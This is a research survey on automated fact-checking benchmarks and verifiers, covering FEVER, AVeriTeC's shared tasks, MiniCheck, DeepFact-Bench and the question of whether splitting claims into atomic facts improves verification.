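ClaimCheck labelled 76.4% of the claims in AVeriTeC's development set correctly, using only web pages published before each claim. ClaimCheck's language model scored 52.0% without any evidence, and the much larger GPT-4o scored 53.2%. Both did worse than a program that always answers "refuted", which would score 61.0%. When Putta and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning throughout the system, accuracy on a sample of 100 claims dropped from 75% to 54%.

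### FEVER

Before 2018, datasets of claims were small or lacked evidence that a program could use. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had 50 annotators write claims and then label them. The annotators received sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, along with the opening sentences of linked pages, and wrote claims that each contained one piece of information. They then paraphrased or negated the claims, made them more general or specific, or replaced a person, thing or relation with a similar or dissimilar one.

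In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" without seeing the sentence it came from. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. About 17% of claims needed more than one sentence as evidence. For example, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

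Thorne and colleagues told annotators to rely on the marked sentences, not their own knowledge. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough info". Five annotators labelled each claim in a 4% sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.68. When the researchers checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels, but some correct labels had insufficient marked evidence.

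Under FEVER's scoring rule, a verifier gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns a complete set of the marked sentences. Thorne and colleagues' own system chose the right label for 50.9% of test claims, but its score under this rule was only 31.9%.

The rule guards against verifiers that rely on patterns in how annotators write. Many annotators negated claims by just adding "not", and Thorne and colleagues redesigned their software to discourage this, but it didn't fully work. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that negation in FEVER was so strongly associated with "refuted" that a system reading only the claim did as well as one that also read the evidence. Label accuracy alone would not have revealed that the system was ignoring the evidence.

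### AVeriTeC

FEVER's claims also differ from those that journalists check, since annotators made the false ones by altering sentences from an encyclopedia. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, instead took their claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. Three people worked on each claim:

- The first extracted it from the article and added missing context, such as which country "we have 21 million unemployed" refers to.
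- The second wrote questions that would help to check the claim, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. The average claim has 2.6 questions.
- The third saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and wrote a verdict and a justification.

If the two verdicts differed, two new annotators repeated the last two steps, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. Comparing the verdicts tests whether the evidence is sufficient, because the third person can't rely on the journalist's article.

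AVeriTeC adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to FEVER's three labels. Journalists mostly choose false or misleading claims to check, so 62% of the test claims are labelled refuted. Only about 6% have the new label, and another 6% are labelled "not enough evidence". When a second group of annotators collected new evidence for 100 claims, their verdicts agreed with the originals at a kappa of 0.62 on a version of the measure suited to unbalanced labels, and 0.50 on the more common Fleiss kappa. The reference labels in this kind of test therefore depend partly on the annotators' judgement.

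A verifier that finds the published fact-check of a claim could copy its verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore barred that fact-check as evidence and limited the annotators' search tool to pages that appeared before the claim. Some later pages still got in because Google sometimes misdates pages and because annotators used the fact-check's date when they couldn't find the claim's. About 6% of answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

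Date limits on search also can't remove what a language model learned in training. The 2025 shared task, a competition on new AVeriTeC claims, used test claims from 2024. Akhtar and colleagues note that Qwen3, the model teams used most, probably learned from text up to about March 2025.

### Counting a verdict only with its evidence

AVeriTeC keeps FEVER's principle that a verdict needs evidence, but the same fact may appear on many web pages, so a program can't just look for the marked sentences. It gives the evidence a score and applies a threshold. For N claims,

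conditional accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[verdict i is correct] × 1[eᵢ passes t]

where eᵢ is the evidence score for claim i and t is the threshold. A correct verdict with poor evidence counts as zero.

The original evidence score paired each of the verifier's questions and answers with the most similar reference and measured how far their wording overlapped. This worked badly because annotators can reasonably check the same claim in different ways. One might check a claim about drinking in South Africa by looking up the country's rank in Africa, and another by looking up litres per person, so their evidence would share few words. In the test with 100 claims, the two sets of human evidence scored 0.22 on average, below the recommended threshold of 0.25.

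For the 2025 shared task, Akhtar and colleagues switched to Ev2R, in which a language model splits the reference evidence into a set A of atomic facts and checks how many of them the retrieved evidence supports:

recall = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[retrieved evidence supports a]

This is FActScore's formula with the reference evidence as the text and the retrieved evidence as the source. The task used a threshold of 0.5 and counted only the first ten questions and answers. It ignored precision to avoid penalizing verifiers for useful background.

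Suppose the reference evidence on American emissions consists of three facts: the 2007 total, the 2017 total and the rise in 2018. A verifier that finds only the 2007 total has a recall of 0.33 and gets no credit, whatever its verdict. One that finds both totals has a recall of 0.67 and passes, even though it missed the rise that makes the claim misleading. Like FActScore, Ev2R gives every fact the same weight.

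Ev2R is still an improvement. In 2024 the evidence score had almost no correlation with human ratings. In 2025 the correlation was about 0.41 for how much of the reference evidence a verifier had covered, and 0.24 for the relevance of its evidence. These correlations come from 198 ratings and are still too low to trust the score on a single claim. In one case, retrieved evidence contradicted the reference figures but scored well because the wording was similar.

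### Results of the shared tasks

| | 2024, text | 2025, text | 2026, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 1,215 | 1,000 | 352 |
| Language models | Any | Open models on one 23 GB graphics card | Any |
| Evidence measure | Word overlap | Share of reference facts found | Share of reference evidence found, including images |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best score | 63% | 33.2% | 54.6% |
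| Organisers' baseline | – | 20.2% | 11.4% |

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 63% for the first competition. The fall to 33.2% a year later doesn't mean that verifiers got worse, because the organisers had changed the claims, the evidence measure and the threshold. They had also restricted the teams to open models that took no more than a minute per claim on average, because fact-checking organisations often can't afford large commercial ones.

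The 2025 task was easier than real fact-checking in one respect. Each verifier searched a prepared collection of about 1,000 web addresses per claim, which included the annotators' own sources. The organisers built the collection partly with the annotators' questions, which a verifier would not have in ordinary use. In a sample of 20 claims, searching the web for the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while searching with all the queries used to build the collection found it for 19.

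The evidence requirement lowers scores considerably. HerO 2, which came second in 2025, predicted 69.2% of verdicts correctly on the development set but had a conditional accuracy of 27.1% on the test set. The claims in the two sets differ, so the requirement may not account for the whole gap. All the verifiers also had particular trouble with numerical claims, averaging 16%, compared with 30% on claims about events and properties.

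No verifier in 2025 scored above 10% on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" claims, and several scored zero. These two labels made up 5.9% of the test set and "refuted" made up 71.9%, so teams had little reason to improve on the rare labels, and some never predicted them. This is a serious weakness for users, because a verifier will tend to call a claim true or false when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting.

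The 2026 task, AVerImaTeC, covered claims that combine text with images, such as a photograph with a false caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six teams beat the baseline and that the top three used commercial models. The rare labels remained difficult. The baseline had the highest score on "not enough evidence", at 19%. The winning team scored 29% on "conflicting evidence", or two claims out of seven, and every other team scored zero.

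Images also made the evidence harder to grade. The automatic score had a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings of coverage, compared with about 0.5 between two human raters. For the winning team, the correlation between the automatic score and human ratings was close to zero. That team submitted only text. Human raters often found this sufficient, but the automatic score required a matching image wherever the reference evidence had one.

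### Larger models and more roles

A low score in these competitions can come from poor searching or from poor judgement of what the search found. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) removed the search. Every system received the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, which was the annotators' questions and answers mixed with some written for other claims. The sample was also more balanced, with 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 without enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence.

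They compared three ways of using more computation on a claim: running a larger model, asking the same model five times with the evidence reordered and taking a majority vote, and dividing the work among several roles. They call the third a Tribunal. Two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to support, and fixed rules turn the accepted findings into a verdict. If no finding is accepted, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough evidence".

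In the table, "9B" stands for nine billion parameters, a measure of a model's size. A decided verdict is any label except "not enough evidence".

| System | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of decided verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 30B, asked once | 99 | 79 | 72% |
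| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |

The smallest of the four models did best when each was asked once, mainly because the others declined to decide so often. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B model answered that there was not enough evidence. The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the 27B model followed them more literally. Its lower score is partly due to applying a stricter standard than the annotators did.

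The set-up may also have favoured the 9B model, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed their instructions with it, compressed all the models and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Putta and colleagues also found no gain from a larger model. The 32B version of ClaimCheck scored 76.0% and the 4B version 76.4%, though they tested the larger one on only 100 claims. Neither result shows how the largest commercial models would compare, but both suggest testing a model on the task before assuming that size will help.

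The vote of five added ten correct verdicts. The Tribunal did worse than asking the 9B model once, because it abstained on 132 claims. But when Pavlíček and colleagues used the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the 9B model's elsewhere, they got 195 right, almost the same as the vote and at a similar cost. These gains are small compared with the effect of reordering the evidence, which changed whether the answer was right on 8% of claims.

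The balanced sample also shows performance on the rare labels more clearly. The 9B model correctly labelled 33 of the 45 claims without enough evidence, but it used that label 93 times, mostly wrongly. It correctly labelled only seven of the 45 conflicting claims, and no version of the Tribunal got any of them right. Conflicting evidence therefore remains a problem even when a verifier is given the right evidence.

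### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

With so few possible labels, a verifier can reach the right one by luck, from memory or through faulty reasoning. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly answered "supported", but cited a nonexistent statement by the US Department of Agriculture.

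Pavlíček and colleagues tested for this by removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only the material written for other claims. The two single models and two Tribunals still decided on 7% to 14% of the claims, and between 63% and 81% of those verdicts matched the reference label. One Tribunal quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The auditor had approved the quotation, which was genuine but had nothing to do with animals.

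*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, August 2026) examined the reasoning behind models' verdicts. It used 84 false claims, each misrepresenting a real scientific paper, and expert reviews explaining what was wrong with them. Three language models received each claim with the full paper it misrepresents, and had to give a verdict and an explanation. GPT-5 called the claim incorrect in 74.6% of runs, Qwen3-32B in 73.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 44.6%.

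The researchers then had GPT-5 convert each explanation into a graph. Each path runs from the claim to the study's details, its findings, a premise that exposes the error, and the name of the fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. A model's path matched an expert's if it named the same fallacy and the other parts had similar meanings. If a path didn't match, the researchers checked whether the paper supported it, and three language models judged whether the path was relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict.

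| Model | Claims with reasoning that matched the expert's | Paths that matched or were otherwise valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 86.9% |

The first column counts all 84 claims, and the second counts only the paths in explanations that led to the right verdict. The models seldom reasoned as the experts did, but most of their paths were acceptable. Between 13% and 20% were not, so the models sometimes reached the right verdict for bad reasons in this sample. The estimate is rough because one researcher checked the paths against the papers alone, knowing which model had produced each one. Also, the three language models that judged relevance were the same three being tested.

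The verdicts are weaker evidence of skill than they look. All three models called the claims incorrect more often without the paper than with it, and GPT-5 reached 84.9% without it. The models may have seen the claims or the reviews in training, or they may tend to answer "incorrect" when a health claim sounds doubtful. Every claim in the set was false, so that tendency would raise their scores.

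Defenders of verdict prediction can reply that conditional scoring was designed for this problem, and it does catch many cases. ChatGPT beat Schlichtkrull and colleagues' system when only labels were scored, with a macro F1 of 0.39 against 0.23. But it scored lower, 10% against 15%, when a verdict also needed matching evidence. The passage about React 365 would fail too, because it covers none of the facts in the reference evidence.

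The reply only partly succeeds. The AVeriTeC score compares a verifier's answers with the reference answers, not with the pages the verifier cites, so an invented answer will pass if it matches the reference. Sound evidence can also fail if it differs from the reference. In the 2025 human evaluation, raters judged 79% of the retrieved evidence mostly or very relevant, but judged that 41% of it covered little or none of the reference evidence. Ghafoor and colleagues found many valid paths outside the experts' explanations, which suggests that such differences are common.

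The score also doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the evidence. A verifier could find just over half of the reference facts, misunderstand them, answer "refuted" because most claims in the dataset are false, and receive full credit. Thorne et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. both recommend human evaluation as a more reliable check on evidence. This evaluation could follow AVeriTeC's own procedure by having a person who sees only the claim and the verifier's evidence decide which verdict they justify.

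## The case for one verifier that does both jobs, and how far it carries over

Both kinds of test depend on judging whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. FActScore's verifier makes this judgement dozens of times for one biography, and AVeriTeC's third annotator made it once for each claim. The judgement doesn't depend on who wrote the claim. An encyclopedia article that dates Tilda Verrano's field guide to 1963 contradicts the year 1958 in a newspaper just as it does in a chatbot's answer. On this view, researchers need only one good verifier and one benchmark to test it on, and an improvement for one task will also help with the other.

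The computation required is another argument for sharing a verifier. *MiniCheck* (2024) calculates that checking one FActScore biography takes between 130 and 205 judgements, because each atomic claim has to be compared with five passages. A small model trained to make these judgements could do so with little computation, wherever the claims came from.

### MiniCheck and LLM-AggreFact

MiniCheck is a verifier of this kind. It takes a document D and a claim c, usually a whole sentence, and outputs M(D, c), which is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. If there are several documents, one supporting document is enough:

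verdict(c) = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

The formula assumes that no claim needs evidence from two documents at once.

Few datasets of real errors were available for training, so the researchers had GPT-4 write most of the examples. Their first method starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the claim that Verrano studied at Padua, these might be "Verrano went to the same university as her brother" and "Her brother studied at Padua".
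3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences left out. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information doesn't establish the atomic claim, the document becomes an example of missing support.

If a document mentions Padua and Verrano's brother but not where she studied, it shares many words with the claim but doesn't support it. Training on such pairs teaches the model to check every part of a claim and to combine information from several sentences.

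The second method starts from real documents, so that the training texts look more like those in actual use. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the sentences of that third one at a time and check automatically which parts of the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two thirds, which may support some of the same facts indirectly.

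The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from an existing dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the combined set.

MiniCheck was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets with human labels. The claims come from summaries, from answers based on retrieved documents, and from answers for which people found evidence afterwards. Only one dataset consists of claims written by people. MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for the best earlier specialised verifier. Running the 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. These models are now old, but the results showed that a small verifier could roughly match a leading general model at judging whether evidence supports a claim, without separate tuning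 for each dataset.

Even so, MiniCheck's accuracy ranged from 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, to 86.2% on another dataset. GPT-4's accuracy varied about as much. Verdict prediction also requires searching for evidence and distinguishing contradicted claims from unmentioned ones. The benchmark tests neither, because it supplies the documents and gives both kinds of claim the same label.

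### Verifying and generating as separate abilities

One objection to using language models as verifiers is that they get facts wrong themselves. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) compared how well models of the time stated facts and how well they verified them. They had four models complete sentences from the opening words of FEVER claims and write paragraphs about subjects from Wikipedia. Three annotators then checked each sentence against Wikipedia.

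FLAN-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, was the least accurate generator. Only 10% of the sentences in its paragraphs were factual, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. Yet FLAN-T5 was the best verifier overall. With ten retrieved passages per claim, it judged 93.8% of FEVER claims correctly, against 91.7% for GPT-3.5 and 92.8% for ChatGPT. On sentences from the model-written paragraphs, its scores correlated at 0.67 with human judgements, compared with 0.53 for ChatGPT's and 0.40 for GPT-3.5's.

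A verifier with good evidence needs much less stored knowledge than a generator. Without any evidence, FLAN-T5's accuracy on FEVER fell to 74.4%, below ChatGPT's 82.0%. When Guan and colleagues supplied only a made-up sentence that pointed to the wrong verdict, accuracy fell to 9.4% for FLAN-T5 and 24.0% for ChatGPT. Both models mostly followed the evidence, although ChatGPT relied somewhat more on its stored knowledge.

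This supports the idea of a single judgement, separate from knowledge of the subject. It also means a verifier can be no more reliable than its evidence. FLAN-T5 did worse on sentences by the larger generators, so a verifier that works on one model's text may not work as well on a stronger model's.

### Shared software and datasets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFactCheck*, built software for both tasks, with three modules:

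- CustChecker checks a text by a person or a model. The user chooses a program for each of three steps (extracting claims, retrieving evidence and judging the claims) and can combine parts of different systems.
- LLMEval rates generators on 6,480 questions from seven datasets. It compares short answers with reference answers and runs an automatic checker on long ones.
- CheckerEval rates verifiers on text that people have already labelled, and ranks them by accuracy, speed and cost.

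The modules are meant to improve one another. The best verifier in CheckerEval can grade answers in LLMEval, and people can label those answers to create new tests for verifiers.

Wang and colleagues used a checker called FacTool with GPT-3.5 to grade answers by GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models. It accepted between 89% and 94% of the claims. When they tested the same combination on labelled claims from Factcheck-Bench, it found 62% of the false claims, but only 37% of the claims it called false were actually false. The error rates it gives for the three models are therefore rough estimates at best, which is why the checker also needs to be tested on labelled claims.

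The verifier test also leaves out a step that the generator test depends on, which is extracting claims from an answer. Every system received the same ready-made claims, so a high rank doesn't show that a system can do this step properly.

Factcheck-Bench was designed to expose such gaps by labelling the intermediate steps as well as the final result. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the dataset splits 94 answers by language models into 678 claims, marks 661 of them as worth checking, and labels those as supported, partially supported, not supported or refuted. An accompanying program, Factcheck-GPT, extracts claims, retrieves evidence, judges the claims against it and writes corrections. The separate labels let researchers tell whether a system mistook an opinion for a claim or misjudged a real claim.

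LLM-Oasis, the dataset by Scirè and colleagues in which GPT-4 falsified one claim per Wikipedia passage, is intended for training and testing the whole process from text to verdict. It contains 81,275 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair are paraphrases, so a model can't succeed by recognising a passage it saw in training. They should also be identical except for the false part, so that a model can't use other differences to tell which text is false. Five linguists checked samples from each step and found that 98.6% of the falsified claims contradicted the originals and about 89% of the false texts represented their claims correctly.

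The false claims are still an artificial selection. The instructions barred GPT-4 from changing dates, numbers or names and from simply adding "not". GPT-4 didn't always comply (the Amazon example replaces Brazil with Peru), but the dataset was designed to exclude ordinary mistakes like the wrong year in Verrano's biography.

Scirè and colleagues also used LLM-Oasis to train a claim extractor, a retriever and a verifier. For each claim, the verifier goes through the retrieved passages in order and stops at the first one that supports or contradicts it. If no passage does either, the verifier accepts the claim. Given the encyclopedia article on Verrano, this system would accept that she spoke Slovene and kept bees. FActScore would count both claims as unsupported, even if it agreed with this system about every passage.

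### Human misinformation and model errors

Journalists choose claims that seem doubtful and important enough to check, while a factuality evaluation covers nearly every checkable statement in an answer, including routine ones. Factuality evaluations therefore contain a much smaller share of false claims. In the three sets of labelled model answers that Wang and colleagues used to compare verifiers, between 23% and 28% of the claims were false, compared with about 72% in AVeriTeC's 2025 test set. Researchers had collected the questions behind those answers to expose errors, so the share in everyday use may be lower. A difference in the share of false claims can by itself change a verifier's measured performance.

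The errors also have different causes. Wang and colleagues list three for language models: missing knowledge, reliance on a false premise or on the model's own earlier mistake, and outdated information. People make these mistakes too, but they also mislead on purpose, often by selecting true facts, as in the claim about American greenhouse emissions. Catching that claim requires a verifier to detect missing context, whereas catching a detail that a model invented more often requires it to detect that no source mentions the detail. When Song and colleagues' annotators checked model-written claims, they found far fewer contradictions than inconclusive results.

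Guan and colleagues directly tested whether a verifier trained on FEVER also works on text written by language models. They measured how often each verifier scored a factual statement higher than a non-factual one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Statements | Verifier trained on FEVER | FLAN-T5, without this training |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER claims | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Sentences completed by models | 88.6% | 93.1% |
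| Sentences from model-written paragraphs | 85.9% | 88.0% |

Both verifiers did worse on model-written text, and the drop was larger for the one trained on FEVER. It also accepted too many sentences that were not factual. In the paragraphs, only 36% of the sentences it accepted were factual, compared with 76% for FLAN-T5. The comparison is imperfect because FLAN-T5 was a much larger model and the model-written sets included statements without evidence, which the researchers had removed from the FEVER set. The second difference would also arise in practice, because a verifier trained only on supported and refuted claims has not learned to handle claims that the evidence doesn't mention.

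### One set of systems on four datasets

A verifier that works on one verdict dataset can also fail on another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues ran the same systems on AVeriTeC and three other datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026). SciFact contains expert-written claims about biomedical research, ClimateCheck contains social media posts about the climate, and ClimateFEVER contains climate claims checked against Wikipedia.

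The systems included AIC CTU, which won the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task, and SANCTUARY, another entrant. The researchers compared them with much simpler programs, including a classifier given the words of the claim but no evidence. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier, claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
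| Llama 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B with retrieved evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY had the highest score on three datasets, but on ClimateCheck it scored little more than half as high as the word-frequency classifier. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on claims from each dataset and SANCTUARY was not. The classifier's high score also suggests that the wording of the ClimateCheck posts often reveals the label. Still, a user who chose SANCTUARY for its results on the other datasets would have greatly overestimated its performance on ClimateCheck.

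Much of the trouble came from searching for evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. On ClimateCheck, Llama 70B was 19.4 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. The dataset's posts use slang and hashtags, and its evidence consists of 394,269 scientific abstracts, so a search that relies on shared words often finds the wrong abstracts.

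A stronger model didn't remove the problem. On a small sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81.0% correctly from the claim alone, 38.1% with documents from a simple word-matching search, and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence. Letting the model ask for a second search raised the 38.1% only to 47.6%.

These figures may understate how well the model judged the documents it received. If a search finds nothing relevant, "not enough evidence" is a reasonable verdict on those documents, but it counts as an error when the reference label is "refuted". The high score without evidence may come partly from what the model had memorized about published claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a complete system depends on its search than of how well the model judges documents.

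The study included no dataset of model answers, so it can't show how well these systems would do in a factuality evaluation. But a system that works on political claims and fails on climate posts needs a new test before anyone uses it to grade a chatbot.

### Research reports

Huang and colleagues provide that kind of test for a newer form of text, long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. Their benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, published in March 2026, consists of sentences from these reports. A sentence may combine findings from several papers, and a difficult one can take hours to check.

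The researchers first tested whether people could label these sentences reliably. They recruited PhD students to check reports in their own specialities and hid test items with known answers among the sentences. Most of these items contained a deliberately inserted error. The students judged only 60.8% of the test items correctly.

The researchers then had the students review their labels with the help of automatic verifiers. Whenever a verifier's verdict differed from a label, the student looked at the verifier's evidence and decided whether to change the label. After three rounds, with a stronger verifier each time, accuracy on the hidden items reached 90.9%.

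Earlier verifiers such as SAFE and VeriScore give a verdict for each atomic claim, but DeepFact-Bench has one label per sentence. For most of these verifiers, Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts as follows:

1. If any atomic claim is contradicted, the sentence is contradicted.
2. Otherwise, if any atomic claim is inconclusive, the sentence is inconclusive.
3. Otherwise, the sentence is supported.

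For the final comparison, they merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". SAFE has no separate label for contradicted claims, so one unsupported claim made the whole sentence unsupported. If SAFE labeled every claim in a sentence irrelevant, they counted its answer as wrong.

Under this rule, two of the four sentences in Verrano's biography are supported. The sentence about the field guide fails because of the date, and the last sentence fails because the encyclopedia doesn't mention Slovene or bees. The biography would score 50% by sentence instead of 70% by atomic claim, even though the verdicts on the atomic claims are the same.

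All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1 as their language model. The third column shows how many of the supported sentences each verifier accepted, and the last column shows how many of its accepted sentences were supported.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Accepted sentences that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
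| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

The first four verifiers came from earlier work on short factual claims. The published figures imply that about 60% of the test sentences were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have been slightly more accurate than any of the four. These verifiers rejected many correct sentences, mainly because they looked for support in short search extracts, while the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper. GPT-Researcher, a general research program adapted for checking, instead accepted almost every sentence.

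The rule for combining verdicts probably also lowered the four verifiers' scores. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct atomic claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 34% of correct sentences with four claims (1 − 0.9⁴). The rule is fair because it matches the benchmark's definition of a supported sentence, but a verifier can do much worse under it than in a test on atomic claims.

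DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' verifier, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, summarises them and then queries each one in detail. With GPT-4.1, it cost about $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

Some caution is needed about DeepFact-Eval's lead over the other verifiers, because versions of it proposed changes to the benchmark's labels in two of the three review rounds. The students made the final decisions and didn't know how good each verifier was, but the labels may still favour DeepFact-Eval's way of reasoning.

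### Which parts of a verifier carry over

Judging a claim against relevant evidence carries over best between the two jobs. MiniCheck did this on ten datasets with one model and one cut-off. DeepFact-Eval, which also searches for its own evidence, agreed with the existing labels on 84.6% of claims in a SciFact sample and 82.0% in a Factcheck-Bench sample. The SciFact claims come from experts and the Factcheck-Bench claims from language models, so this result is some of the better evidence for a shared verifier.

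However, DeepFact-Eval agreed with only 55% of the labels in a sample from ExpertQA. Huang and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to unreliable labels. When specialists rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. But this check covered only disputed claims, so it could raise the verifier's estimated accuracy but not lower it.

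Search methods carry over much less well. On SciFact, Usmanova and colleagues found that the top five documents from AIC CTU's search contained 73% of the relevant evidence, compared with 22% for simple word matching. On AVeriTeC, word matching did better, with 13% compared with 7% for AIC CTU. A verifier used on a new subject may therefore need a new search method and document collection, even if the model that judges the evidence stays the same.

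The steps before the search depend on the task. AVeriTeC's annotators had already added missing context to each claim, so a verifier built for that dataset never learned to add it. In a chatbot's answer, the verifier must first find the claims and work out what each pronoun refers to. One solution is to use the whole report, as DeepFact-Eval does, but a claim that arrives on its own has no surrounding report.

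Each use needs its own labels and rules for combining them. MiniCheck can't distinguish a false claim from one the evidence doesn't mention, so it can't produce AVeriTeC's verdicts without further training. LLM-Oasis's verifier can make that distinction, but its rule of accepting unmentioned claims would inflate a generator's factual precision score.

Usmanova and colleagues recommend testing a verifier on more than one subject, once with the annotators' evidence and once with evidence it finds itself. They also recommend comparing it with a simple classifier that sees only the claim. A low score with the annotators' evidence points to a problem with the verifier's judgement or the labels. If the score drops only when the verifier searches for its own evidence, replacing the search method is likely to help more than replacing the model.

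## Whether splitting text into smaller claims improves the check

Many of the verifiers compared so far judge claims that another program has extracted from a longer text, so their results depend partly on how well that program works. Researchers disagree about whether splitting text this way helps.

The main argument for splitting is that it isolates errors. A verifier may overlook a wrong date in a sentence with four facts, but is less likely to miss it when the date is the only fact to check. However, a splitting program can lose context, change the meaning of a claim or leave one out. Each extra claim also needs its own verdict and often its own search.

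*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that splitting claims improved fact-checking in some studies and worsened it in others. *MiniCheck* tested splitting on its own benchmark, dividing each claim, usually into two to four parts, and accepting it only if the document supported every part. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, and the results for specialised verifiers were mixed. Splitting also made the check two to four times as expensive, so the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

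### Supported parts in a misleading sentence

Suppose that a model writes: "The success of her field guide led to Verrano's appointment as director of the botanical garden." The encyclopedia confirms that the guide was a success and that she directed the garden. But it dates her appointment to 1955 and the guide to 1963. A program might split the sentence like this:

| Claim | In the encyclopedia | Verdict |
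|---|---|---|
| Verrano wrote a field guide | Yes | Supported |
| The guide was a success | Yes | Supported |
| Verrano became director of the botanical garden | Yes | Supported |

The sentence has a factual precision of 100%, but it is false because Verrano got the post eight years before the guide appeared. The program kept the facts and dropped the causal link between them. A verifier that read the whole sentence could reject it by comparing the dates. A verifier could also catch the error if it received a fourth claim, "The success of the guide led to Verrano's appointment", which would lower the precision to 75%.

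*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) lists the typical errors that Hu and colleagues identified: omitted context, ambiguity, splitting too finely and altering the original meaning. These errors can raise or lower a score. An unresolved pronoun can make a true claim fail, and omitting a cause or condition can let a false sentence pass.

### Evidence for each part

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier results conflicted because studies differed in the evidence they attached to each part of a claim and in how reliably they labelled the parts. They used Twitter rumours from five breaking news events. They kept posts with several verbs and sentences, a rough sign that a claim combines several facts, and discarded those without usable evidence, which left 399 complex claims.

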